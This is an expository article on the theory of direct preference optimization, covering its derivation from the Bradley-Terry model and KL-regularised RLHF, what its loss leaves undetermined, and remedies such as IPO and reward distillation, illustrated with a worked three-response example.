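# Theoretical analyses of what direct preference optimization learns

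## From human comparisons to the DPO loss

Direct preference optimization (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on human judgements about which of two responses is better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the procedure that Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, credit with aligning ChatGPT and Claude. RLHF first trains a separate reward model to score responses, then uses reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce higher-scoring ones. DPO skips both steps and trains the language model directly on pairs of responses, using a simple classification loss. Rafailov and colleagues claimed that this loss optimises the RLHF objective exactly.

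The DPO paper appeared in May 2023, when many groups were struggling to reproduce RLHF in the open. In *Lecture 6* of a course on post-training (the training that follows pretraining), Lambert recalls that practitioners took until about that autumn to find data and settings that made DPO work. Two open models, Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2, then prompted a lot of research on DPO and its variants. Developers now treat DPO as one of several interchangeable optimisers within many rounds of feedback and training.

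A theoretical literature on what a model learns when it minimises the DPO loss grew alongside the use of DPO. Nearly all of these analyses start from the original derivation and examine what happens when one of its steps is applied to real data or a real network.

### Policies and preference pairs

A language model gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one) in light of the text so far. The product of these token probabilities is the probability of a whole response y to a prompt x, written π(y|x). In reinforcement learning a rule that picks actions with given probabilities is a policy, and a language model fits the description if a whole response counts as one action. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set up their problem this way: the environment presents a prompt, the model responds,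 a reward arrives and the episode ends. (Treating each token as a separate action leads to a different reading of DPO, which comes later.)

Before preference training, developers usually fine-tune the pretrained model on demonstrations of good responses. They keep a frozen copy of the result as the reference policy, π_ref. The policy being trained, π_θ, starts out identical to π_ref, and training adjusts its parameters, θ.

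The data are triples of a prompt x, a chosen response y_w and a rejected response y_l. In the standard recipe, both responses come from the reference policy, and a human labeler marks the better one. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) explain in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* that they asked for comparisons because people in early experiments found it hard to give consistent fine-grained numerical scores, while comparisons turned out to be almost as useful. To train OpenAI's InstructGPT models, Ouyang and colleagues used about 40 contractors, who ranked four to nine responses per prompt, so each ranking produced 6 to 36 pairs. These labelers agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. Because people can disagree about the same pair, any model of such data has to predict probabilities of preference.

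### From comparisons to a reward

The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians introduced in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind. In the form that the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents, each item i has a latent strength p_i > 0, and a judge prefers i to j with probability p_i / (p_i + p_j). Writing each strength as the exponential of a score, p_i = exp(r_i), turns this into

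P(y_1 preferred to y_2 | x) = σ(r(x, y_1) − r(x, y_2)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. The score r(x, y) is the reward. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, who fitted such rewards to people's choices between one- to two-second clips of Atari games and simulated robots, compare it to the Elo system in chess: the gap between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other.

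As an example for this and later sections, suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C, with true rewards 0, 1 and 2. Under Bradley–Terry, people prefer B to A with probability σ(1), about 73%, and C to B with the same probability. They prefer C to A with probability σ(2), about 88%.

The first stage of RLHF estimates the rewards from data. A network r_φ takes a prompt and a response and outputs a number, and training adjusts it to make the recorded choices as likely as possible. For pairs, this means minimising the average of

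−log σ(r_φ(x, y_w) − r_φ(x, y_l)).

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used this loss for summaries of Reddit posts, and Ouyang and colleagues then applied it to general instructions. The loss is ordinary logistic regression on reward differences, where r_φ(x, y_w) − r_φ(x, y_l) is the predicted log odds that a labeler picks y_w.

Preference probabilities depend only on differences between rewards, so the data cannot determine the rewards' overall level. Adding 5 to the rewards of A, B and C leaves every preference probability unchanged. The constant can also differ from prompt to prompt, so rewards are identifiable "only up to prompt-dependent shifts", in the words of the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026). Ouyang and colleagues and Stiennon and colleagues both set the level by convention, shifting the reward model so that human-written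 responses scored zero on average. In DPO, the same freedom lets an otherwise intractable term drop out.

### The objective that RLHF maximises

Once we have a reward function, we can train the policy to maximise its average reward. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) shows that if one response has the highest reward, the best policy under this objective gives it all the probability. In the example, the model would always produce C. This collapse follows from the objective itself, so it would occur even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. The paper cites experiments in translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation where maximising reward made models less fluent and less diverse.

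RLHF therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. For each prompt it seeks the policy π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the expectation runs over responses y from π. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(π ‖ π_ref), is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the same responses. It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. The coefficient β > 0 sets the price of departure: a large β keeps the policy near the reference, and a small β lets it chase reward.

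Stiennon and colleagues say the penalty discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output and keeps its responses similar to those on which the reward model was accurate. Ziegler and colleagues also relied on the penalty to keep text coherent and on topic in their literary style tasks, because their labelers judged only the style of a continuation.

Suppose the reference policy gives A, B and C probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and let β = 1. Leaving the policy unchanged gives an average reward of 0.7 and no penalty. Always producing C, the best response, gives a reward of 2 but incurs a penalty of log(1/0.2), about 1.61, for a net 0.39. This is worse than leaving the policy unchanged, and the optimal policy lies somewhere between the two.

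In practice, RLHF approaches that optimum by trial and error, because text consists of discrete tokens and the objective can't be differentiated through the sampling step. The usual algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), samples responses from the current policy, scores each with the reward model minus the penalty, and makes high-scoring responses more likely, while limiting how far each update can move the policy. It also needs another network, the critic, to estimate the expected reward.

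*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (September 2026) notes that reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards has the same KL-regularised objective, but with rewards from a correctness check instead of human preferences. It also notes that PPO and GRPO, a related method without a critic, optimise surrogates that only approximate this objective. In theorems that compare DPO with "RLHF", the term "RLHF" usually refers to the objective's exact solution, which a given PPO run may not reach.

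### The optimum in closed form

That exact solution has a formula, and the proof is short. Fix a prompt. Maximising the objective is the same as minimising its negative divided by β:

E[log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − r(x, y)/β].

Since r/β = log exp(r/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

E[log(π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β)))].

This looks like a KL divergence between π and the expression in the denominator, except that the denominator's values do not sum to one over all responses. Call their sum Z(x), the partition function:

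Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β).

Dividing by Z(x) gives a proper probability distribution,

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

and the quantity to minimise becomes KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x). The term log Z(x) does not depend on π. The divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the one and only optimum. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, gets the same result by algebra from that single fact about the divergence, with no calculus. The argument requires the average of exp(r/β) under the reference policy to be finite, which holds whenever the reward has an upper bound.

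In words, the optimal policy multiplies each reference probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results so that they sum to one. For the three responses with β = 1:

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Reference probability × exp(reward) | Optimal probability | Log-ratio, log(π*/π_ref) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.18 | −1.03 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.29 | −0.03 |
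| C | 0.2 | 2 | 1.48 | 0.53 | 0.97 |

Here Z is about 2.79. The optimal policy has an average reward of 1.35 and a penalty of 0.32, for a net of 1.03, compared with 0.7 for the reference policy. C is now the most likely response, but A still appears about 18% of the time because the reference policy produced it so often. Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence, and π* as the posterior.

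The coefficient β controls how strongly that evidence counts. With β = 10, the optimal probabilities are 0.46, 0.31 and 0.23, barely different from the reference. With β = 0.1, the default in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, C gets more than 99.99% of the probability. The rewards are the same in both cases, and people still prefer C to B only 73% of the time, but at β = 0.1 a reward gap of 1 multiplies the odds between two responses by e^10, or about 22,000.

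All of this was known before 2023. Dymetman traces the exponential form through the Boltzmann distribution in statistical physics, work on control theory from the 2000s, and maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, and remarks that language-model researchers largely rediscovered it. Ziegler and colleagues wrote down the optimal policy in 2019. In a test where a sentiment classifier supplied the reward, they drew many continuations from the reference model and reweighted them by exp(r/β) to estimate the highest reward any policy could reach at a given KL divergence. PPO's reward was well below this estimate after two million training continuations, but longer training closed most of the gap.

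The formula is hard to use directly in place of PPO because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. Even with the 24-token continuations and 50,257-token vocabulary that Ziegler and colleagues used, the sum has more than 10^112 terms. Sampling gave them a usable estimate only while the optimal policy stayed fairly close to the reference. At larger divergences, they needed more samples than they could practically draw.

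### From the optimum to a loss on pairs

Rafailov and colleagues got round the obstacle by running the formula backwards. Taking logarithms of both sides and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

A reward function is therefore recoverable from its own optimal policy, up to a term that depends on the prompt alone. Z(x) is as hard to compute as before. But a preference pair holds two responses to the same prompt, and Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between their rewards, so β log Z(x) appears once with each sign and cancels:

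P(y_w preferred to y_l | x) = σ(β log(π*(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π*(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x))).

In the example, the log-ratios of C and A are 0.97 and −1.03. Their difference is 2, the same as the difference in reward, so σ(2) recovers the 88% preference for C.

This equation links human preferences to the optimal policy without mentioning a reward. The optimal policy is unknown, but the preferences are on record, so one can put the trainable policy π_θ in its place and look for the parameters that make the recorded choices most likely. The result is the DPO loss:

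L_DPO(θ) = −E[log σ(β log(π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)))],

with the average taken over the preference data. Set beside the reward-model loss, it is the same logistic regression, except that β log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) stands where the network's score r_φ(x, y) stood. Rafailov and colleagues call this quantity the implicit reward. It is positive for a response that training has made more likely than it was under the reference policy and negative for one that training has made less likely. A pair's loss depends on four numbers only, the log-probabilities of the two responses under the two policies, and training never has to sample from the model. Before the first update the policies coincide, every implicit reward is zero, and each pair costs log 2, about 0.69, the loss of a coin flip. Updates then widen the gap between the chosen and rejected responses' implicit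 rewards; how that moves the probabilities themselves is a separate subject.

Rafailov and colleagues prove that scoring responses by a ratio of probabilities does not restrict which rewards DPO can express, even though the probabilities must sum to one. The proof assumes that β > 0 and that the reference policy gives every response some probability. It groups together all reward functions that differ only by a prompt-dependent shift. Members of a group imply the same preferences and the same optimal policy, so any one of them can represent the group. Exactly one member of each group has the form of an implicit reward, the one for which Z(x) = 1. In the example, this member gives A, B and C the values in the last column of the table, which are the original rewards minus log Z, which is 1.03. The derivation also extends to rankings of more than two responses under the Plackett–Luce model,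 a generalisation of Bradley–Terry in which Z(x) also cancels.

The DPO loss has no separate KL penalty term, but it keeps the penalty's coefficient, β, which converts changes in log-probability into rewards. To predict the 88% preference for C over A, the policy must shift the log odds between them by 2/β from their value under the reference policy. This is a shift of 2 when β = 1 and 20 when β = 0.1. Lambert contrasts DPO, where the dataset and the chosen β determine in advance how far the solution lies from the reference, with online reinforcement learning, which applies the penalty to each new batch of samples. Some online runs also adjust β during training, as Ziegler and colleagues did to hold the divergence at a target value.

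### What the derivation assumes

Each algebraic step above is exact, but whether DPO training produces a policy equal to π* depends on further conditions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists them informally, and *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) states formal versions, with explicit error terms, for a related method. Four of these conditions matter most.

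- People's preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. A single reward function must lie behind all the choices, and reward differences must fix the preference probabilities through the logistic curve. This leaves no room for ties or for cycles in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. It also makes errors vanish as the reward gap grows; Christiano and colleagues, by contrast, built in a constant 10% chance that the rater answers at random.

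- The policy is tabular, meaning that training can set the probability of every response independently, subject only to the total being one. Rafailov and colleagues derive the optimum for "a general non-parametric policy class", which amounts to this. Yang and colleagues ask for less: the best policy that the network can represent need only match the target log-probability differences to within a stated error.

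- The data contain enough comparisons of the relevant responses. Labelers must have compared the responses whose probabilities matter, often enough to pin down the true preference rates. With N independent comparisons, Yang and colleagues put the error in the estimated rates at the order of 1/√N. Theorists often remove this error by working with the population loss, the average over the true preference probabilities, as if data were unlimited.

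- Training runs all the way to the minimum of the loss. Yang and colleagues again relax the condition, requiring only that the trained policy's log-probability differences be close on average to those of the best policy in the class.

The reference policy must give every response some probability and stay fixed throughout training. It should also resemble the model that produced the data. Rafailov and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the chosen responses alone and used it as the reference when the original model was unavailable, as with the public dialogue dataset in their experiments.

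An example with three responses can easily satisfy every condition at once. Labelers compare all three pairs an unlimited number of times, choosing B over A and C over B 73% of the time and C over A 88% of the time, and training can set the three probabilities freely. With β = 1, the policy that minimises the DPO loss then gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53, and the same policy maximises the KL-regularised objective.

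## What the loss fixes at its minimum and what it leaves open

When labelers compare every pair of responses, the DPO loss has a single minimum, which is also the RLHF optimum. Real preference datasets often contain only one or a few pairs per prompt, even though the number of possible responses is enormous. To see what so few comparisons can determine, we can keep the other idealisations (a tabular policy and the population loss) and remove some comparisons.

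### One ratio per comparison

Suppose labelers compare y_1 with y_2 and prefer y_1 with true probability p. The pair's loss depends on the policy only through the gap between the two implicit rewards,

u = β log(π(y_1|x)/π_ref(y_1|x)) − β log(π(y_2|x)/π_ref(y_2|x)),

and equals −p log σ(u) − (1 − p) log σ(−u). Its derivative with respect to u is σ(u) − p, so the minimum lies where σ(u) = p. Under Bradley–Terry, this makes u equal to the difference in true reward. Rearranging gives

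π(y_1|x)/π(y_2|x) = [π_ref(y_1|x)/π_ref(y_2|x)] × exp((r(x, y_1) − r(x, y_2))/β).

The comparison fixes the factor by which the odds between the two responses change from their reference value, but it doesn't constrain their total probability.

Enough of these ratios determine the whole policy. In the running example, comparing A with B and B with C is sufficient, because the ratio of C to A follows by multiplication and the three probabilities must sum to one. In *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*, Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025) build a family of losses on the fact that a target policy's likelihood ratios identify it uniquely, without a reward model or partition function. But if the responses fall into groups that no chain of comparisons connects, the loss fixes only the proportions within each group.

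### Shifts in reward that the data cannot detect

Rafailov and colleagues call two rewards equivalent if they differ only by a function f(x) of the prompt. Equivalent rewards have the same optimal policy, because adding f(x) to the reward multiplies both π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) and its sum over responses, Z(x), by exp(f(x)/β), which cancels when the first is divided by the second. So DPO can leave f(x) undetermined without affecting the optimal policy.

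Each class of equivalent rewards contains only one implicit reward. If two policies π and π′ had implicit rewards that differed by f(x), then π′(y|x) would equal π(y|x) exp(f(x)/β). Summing both sides over all responses gives 1 = exp(f(x)/β), so f(x) = 0 and the policies are identical.

This equivalence applies only to the optimum. Rafailov and colleagues point out that the constant can still affect training, because without the normalising term β log Z(x), a reinforcement learning algorithm's gradient estimates can have high variance. PPO implementations reduce this variance with a learned value function or another baseline.

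When comparisons are incomplete, the data can also miss reward shifts that change the optimal policy. For example, if labelers compare only A and B, adding 5 to the reward of C alone changes none of the recorded preferences. Unlike a prompt-only shift, this raises C's reward relative to those of A and B.

### Responses that nobody compared

Suppose, then, that labelers compare A and B an unlimited number of times and never see C. With β = 1, the minimum requires B to be about 1.63 times as likely as A (their reference ratio of 0.6, multiplied by e). Any probability for C below one is compatible with this. Three of the solutions are:

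| Probability of C | Probability of A | Probability of B | DPO loss | KL divergence from the reference | Reward for C that would make this the RLHF optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.10 | 0.5 |
| 0.53 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 2.0 |
| 0.98 | 0.008 | 0.012 | 0.58 | 1.49 | 5.8 |

In the last row, the model almost always produces a response that no labeler has judged. A and B are both rare, but neither can reach zero probability. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) proves that, under Bradley–Terry, a minimiser gives nonzero probability to every compared response that the reference policy can produce.

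RLHF would select one row. A reward model trained only on A and B would have to extrapolate to C and might do it badly, but it would assign C some reward. The KL-regularised objective has exactly one optimum for each such reward, and because of the KL penalty, C would get a probability of 0.98 only if its reward were about 5.8. The DPO loss on this data has no term that involves C, so it does not penalise the last row.

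*C2-DPO* (2025) describes the usual case of one pair per prompt as an underspecified problem, with two probabilities to learn and one equation to constrain them. Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, call the same gap "likelihood underdetermination" and trace it to a regulariser hidden inside the loss. For a single pair, their decomposition amounts to

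loss = log 2 − (p − ½)u + KL(fair coin ‖ coin with bias σ(u)).

The second term pushes the policy to follow the labels. The third pulls u to zero, where the policy and the reference give the same odds between the two responses. This pull, averaged over all pairs of possible responses, vanishes only when the policy equals the reference, so the term acts as a full regulariser. But standard DPO computes the term on the labelled pairs alone, where it again depends only on the gap between two responses.

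The third term needs no labels, so in principle one can compute it over every response. Guo and colleagues prove that any solution then gives all unlabelled responses the same ratio to their reference probability. A labelled response ends up above or below that ratio depending on whether its win rate is above or below average. In the A-and-B example, if the regulariser treats the three responses as equally likely and has a weight of one, C ends up at about 0.18. The repair also changes the ratio of B to A, the labelled pair, from 1.63 to about 2.9. For a language model, the full sum is intractable, so Guo and colleagues treat all unlabelled responses as one "hyper response", whose probability is one minus the total for the labelled ones.

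The solution a standard DPO run reaches depends on the starting point, the network and the optimiser. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) notes that if the run lowers the probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses, the lost probability must go to responses outside the data.

### An optimum relative to the reference

Even when the comparisons determine the whole policy, they determine it relative to the reference policy. Suppose a prompt has two responses, and the reference policy gives the better one probability 0.1 and the worse one 0.9. With a reward gap of 1 and β = 1, DPO multiplies the odds of the better response by e, from 1:9 to about 1:3.3. The trained model still produces the worse response 77% of the time, although people prefer the better one in 73% of comparisons. This policy is also the exact RLHF optimum, so DPO has worked as intended.

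The better response becomes more likely than the worse one only if the reward gap divided by β exceeds the log of the reference odds against it, which is log 9 here. With a reward gap of 1, any β below about 0.46 is enough, and at β = 0.1 the better response gets more than 99.9% of the probability. But the reference probabilities of real responses can be much further apart, because each is a product over hundreds of tokens. The reference odds against the better response can easily exceed 22,000, the factor by which a reward gap of 1 multiplies the odds in its favor at β = 0.1.

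Hu, He and Wipf (2024), in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization*, regard this dependence on the reference as a defect. They judge policies against an ideal whose probabilities match human preference rates, so that π(y_1|x)/(π(y_1|x) + π(y_2|x)) is the chance that people prefer y_1. For the running example, the ideal gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. If the reference policy already had these probabilities, DPO with β = 1 would still multiply them by exp(r) and renormalize, raising C from 0.67 to 0.87.

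Hu and colleagues prove a general version of this for a reference policy that is ideal on some prompts and poor on others, with one pair of responses per prompt. Their theorem covers any loss that, like DPO's, depends on the difference between the two responses' changes from the reference. Such a loss cannot improve the policy on the poor prompts without making it worse on the good ones. A follow-up, *Explicit Preference Optimization* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2025), gives the intuition. The gap u is zero whenever the policy equals the reference, whatever people prefer, and moving u away from zero can nearly always lower the loss. For DPO, the exception is a pair on which people split evenly.

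Hu, He and Wipf also object to how DPO behaves as β shrinks. Its solution moves past the preference-matching policy and ends up putting all its probability on the best response. In a simulation where the ideal probabilities were 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, DPO with β = 0.00001 gave all the probability to the first response, while their proposed loss came close to the ideal. Their loss also passed a two-prompt test of preservation that DPO failed at every setting they tried. This is to be expected, since they designed the loss to reach this ideal.

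Both complaints apply equally to the exact RLHF optimum, so they are objections to the KL-regularised objective, and they apply to DPO because it solves that objective correctly. It is also debatable whether a model should match preference rates. If 27% of people prefer A to B, a model choosing between the two should not necessarily produce A 27% of the time. Rafailov and colleagues make a similar point about imitation: a model should learn about a misconception that half the population holds, but should not assert it in half of its answers on the subject.

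### Preferences as a description of the update

This dispute turns on how to read preference data. Hu and colleagues take preferences to describe the desired policy itself. Won, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Information*, take them to describe the difference between the desired policy and the reference. They define the differential information distribution as the ratio of the two, rescaled to sum to one:

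q(y) = [π*(y)/π_ref(y)] / Σ_y′ [π*(y′)/π_ref(y′)].

In the running example with β = 1, q gives A, B and C the preference-matching policy's probabilities of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. Hu and colleagues want the model to adopt these probabilities. Won and colleagues treat them as the update to the reference, so multiplying the reference by q and rescaling gives the same 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53 as before.

The name comes from a Bayesian interpretation. A text may have some property, such as being safe or mathematically correct, that doesn't depend on which model wrote it. If conditioning the reference policy on this property produces the target policy, then conditioning a uniform prior on it produces q. Won and colleagues prove that such a property exists for any two policies that give every response nonzero probability. The restriction on the data therefore comes from their account of how the pairs arise,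 not from this interpretation.

In that account, chosen responses come from the reference policy and rejected ones from some other policy, π_l, so the preference label reflects a response's source, not a human judgment. By Bayes' rule, the probability that y_1 is the chosen response in a pair follows a Bradley–Terry model with score log(π_ref(y)/π_l(y)). DPO recovers the target π* if this score equals β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) plus a constant, meaning that the change from π_l to the reference matches the change from the reference to the target, up to the exponent β. Won and colleagues show that when this holds and the data cover all responses, the log-ratio is the only form of reward, up to a constant, for which fitting the preferences yields π*.

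The uniqueness result is sound, but it depends heavily on the matching condition. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) derives the minimiser without choosing a target in advance and finds that DPO reweights the reference according to the ratio between the chosen and rejected distributions. So DPO always learns some policy from such data, and that policy is the one the developer wanted when the matching condition holds. A developer could try to satisfy the condition by drawing rejected responses from a distribution proportional to π_ref(y)(π_ref(y)/π*(y))^β. In the running example, the rejected response would be A 78% of the time, B 17% and C 4%. But this requires already knowing π*, as Won and colleagues acknowledge.

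They also argue that the condition is natural, because it is equivalent to ranking the three policies by how strongly each favours chosen over rejected responses. This argument is looser because the proof treats two preference probabilities as equal when both are close to one. σ(5) and σ(50) are both close to one, but they correspond to very different log-ratios.

Their synthetic test used small softmax policies over a fixed set of classes. They drew the reference logits at random, divided them by a temperature to get the target, and set π_l so that the matching condition held with β = 1. A policy trained with log π as its reward converged to q, as the theory predicts. DPO's log-ratio reward brought the policy closer to the target than four alternative objectives did. Since the data satisfied the matching condition by construction, the result confirms the algebra but leaves open whether human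 preferences satisfy it too.

Won and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on two real instruction-following datasets, UltraFeedback and Magpie-Pro, using either the usual reward, β log(π/π_ref), or β log π, which would be correct if preferences described the target policy directly. They scored the models with a separate 27-billion-parameter reward model, and the usual reward did better at four values of β between 0.02 and 0.2. They conclude that these datasets are better read as encoding the update from the reference policy to the target policy. This is some evidence against the direct reading, but keeping a reference policy in the loss could raise scores for other reasons, such as preventing the model from drifting into poor text.

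Won and colleagues also propose that the entropy of q, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability, predicts how training changes a policy. If q is more spread out than the reference, they expect training to flatten the policy and lower the probability of typical chosen responses. On UltraFeedback, they estimated the entropy associated with the preferences at 464 to 696 nats, depending on β, against 375 for the reference policy. On Magpie-Pro, the estimates were 694 to 882 nats, against 418 for the reference. The probability of chosen responses fell during DPO training on both datasets.

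They then built a variant, DPO-PG, that raises the probability of chosen responses without raising that of rejected ones. It did better than DPO on question-answering benchmarks and worse on WildBench, a test of general instruction-following. The Magpie-Pro results were less clear on Arena-Hard, another such test, where DPO-PG won 19.6% of comparisons and DPO won between 18.5% and 23.4%, depending on β. Won and colleagues describe the link between entropy and flattening as qualitative, and they flag one of their entropy estimates as a possible outlier because it was unstable.

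### What happens when training cannot reach the minimum

All of the results so far assume that training can set each response's probability freely. Hu, He and Wipf argue that DPO's equivalence with RLHF depends on this assumption, which no real training run satisfies. A network has limited capacity, and developers add weight decay, dropout and early stopping. Even a single pass through the data at a fixed learning rate limits training to the policies it can reach in that many steps.

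Their proof uses the case of two responses per prompt, equally likely under the reference, with β = 1. Up to constants, RLHF then minimises KL(π ‖ π*), while DPO minimises KL(π* ‖ π). Both reach zero at π = π*, so without constraints the order of the arguments does not affect the solution. If a constraint rules out π*, the two divergences can have different minimisers. For example, suppose a model must give the first response the same probability on two equally common prompts, where π* gives it 0.5 on one and 0.99 on the other. DPO averages the two probabilities, giving about 0.75, while RLHF averages their log odds, giving about 0.91.

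Hu and colleagues also trained policies over three responses with each objective at β = 0.1, adding the same penalty on the size of the policy to both as a stand-in for weight decay. With no penalty the two solutions were nearly identical, and the distance between them grew considerably as the penalty increased. This supports their theorem, which is only that the solutions can differ. The experiment does not show how far apart they would be for a language model.

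They derive DPO a second time, without rewards or RLHF, to show how little a derivation guarantees about a loss in use. They take a power of the ratio π(y_l|x)/π(y_w|x) under the trained policy and under the reference, and treat the two values as draws from a zero-mean Gaussian with a shared, unknown variance, though they do not believe that preference data are Gaussian. Estimating that variance separately for each pair reproduces the DPO loss exactly.

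Many public datasets have a single label per pair, and Hu and colleagues show that the unconstrained minimum on such data ignores the reference policy, whatever the value of β. Developers rely on constraints such as early stopping to keep the model near the reference, but these constraints break the equivalence with RLHF. Hu and colleagues conclude that any explanation of why DPO often works well in practice must come from the constrained problem that training solves.

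## When preferences do not fit the assumed model

The population loss on a pair reaches its minimum at a finite gap because people disagree. If 27% of labelers pick the other response, widening the gap too far raises the loss on their labels by more than it lowers the loss on the rest. A dataset with one label per pair doesn't record this disagreement, so the pair's loss is −log σ(u), where u is again the gap between the two implicit rewards. This loss falls from 0.69 at u = 0 to 0.13 at u = 2 and 0.007 at u = 5, and it keeps falling as u grows, so no finite gap minimizes it.

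With a larger β, a smaller change in the log odds between the two responses is enough to reach any given u. But the loss has no minimum at any finite u, so the log odds keep growing whatever β is.

### One label per pair

Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, trace the problem to the Bradley–Terry model. If people always prefer y_1 to y_2, the model can match this only with an infinite reward gap, and the optimal policy then gives y_2 zero probability at every β. Small samples can produce the same result even when people disagree. If 80% of people prefer y_1, three labelers will all choose the same response 52% of the time, and data from a single labeler will always be unanimous.

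A single dissenting label gives the loss a finite minimum. If nine out of ten labelers choose y_1, the loss is lowest at u = log 9, about 2.2. A neural network produces similar values of u for similar pairs, which in effect averages their labels, so dissenting labels on other pairs can also keep u finite. The divergence is therefore most serious for a tabular policy, or for a network large enough and trained long enough to fit each label separately.

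Azar and colleagues demonstrated the tabular case with three responses and one label for each pair, where the labels formed a consistent ranking. They trained a policy with one free parameter per response for 18,000 steps. DPO gave all the probability to the top response at every β they tried.

A reward model trained on the same labels has the same problem in principle, because its loss is also lowest when the reward gaps are infinite. Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF avoids this in practice because developers regularise the reward model, which makes it underfit. The rewards stay finite, so the KL penalty still has some effect when the policy is trained in the second stage. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this protection.

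Their remedy starts from a more general objective,

E[Ψ(P(y preferred to y′))] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where y comes from the policy, y′ comes from a fixed comparison policy μ, and Ψ is any non-decreasing function. Under Bradley–Terry, setting Ψ to the log odds, log(q/(1 − q)), recovers the RLHF objective up to a constant. Log odds have no upper limit, and they reward gains near certainty disproportionately: going from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3, while going from 50% to 60% adds 0.4. Identity preference optimization (IPO) instead uses Ψ(q) = q, so a response's reward is its average win rate against μ, which cannot exceed one.

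Azar and colleagues turn this into a loss on labelled pairs,

(h − 1/(2β))²,

where h is the change from the reference in the log odds of the chosen response over the rejected one. Each label enters the calculation twice, once in each order, with targets of 1/β and 0, and the squared errors balance halfway between. The target is finite, and β controls it. If the reference policy gives two responses equal probability and people always prefer the first, IPO gives the first a probability of 62% at β = 1 and 99.3% at β = 0.1. DPO heads for 100% in both cases.

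IPO achieves this by solving a different problem from RLHF. Suppose Bradley–Terry does hold, labels are plentiful, and people prefer one response in a pair 73% of the time. With β = 1, the RLHF optimum and DPO both raise the log odds of that response by 1, while IPO's loss on the pair is lowest when the log odds rise by about 0.23. Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on problems with three or four responses and left language models to later work.

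### Degenerate optima and reward distillation

In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) analyze what DPO can learn from hard labels when most responses are missing from the data. They assume that no response appears in more than one pair and that the policy has a separate parameter for each response. The DPO loss then approaches its lowest value if and only if the total probability of all rejected responses goes to zero while every chosen response keeps some probability, however small.

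In the running example, suppose one labeler prefers B to A and nobody judges C. The loss approaches zero as A's probability vanishes, whether B gets nearly all the probability or C gets 99.9% and B gets 0.1%. Many labels comparing A and B would fix the ratio of their probabilities even if nobody judged C, but with a single label even that ratio has no finite target. Fisch and colleagues point out that β can slow the approach to such a policy but does not change the endpoint.

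They also examine a toy language model that ignores word order and gives each token a fixed probability. Suppose the chosen response is "the cat sat happily" and the rejected one is "the cat sat quietly". The first three words cancel in the DPO loss, so training raises only "happily" and lowers only "quietly". Eventually, the model repeats "happily" four times, and the probability of the chosen sentence goes to zero. A real language model conditions each token on the preceding ones, so the example only illustrates how a policy can satisfy the loss with text that nobody chose.

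Fisch and colleagues bring back an explicit reward model to fix this. They train one on the preference data, score the responses once in advance, and then fit the policy with the loss

(r(x, y_1) − r(x, y_2) − [β log(π_θ(y_1|x)/π_ref(y_1|x)) − β log(π_θ(y_2|x)/π_ref(y_2|x))])².

This method, reward distillation, trains the policy so that its implicit reward differences match the reward model's score differences. The response pairs need no preference labels at this stage. If the pairs cover all prompts and responses and the reward is finite, the policy that minimises the loss is exactly the RLHF optimum for that reward, whether or not preferences follow Bradley–Terry. IPO is in effect the special case in which the chosen response's score exceeds the rejected one's by the same fixed amount in every pair.

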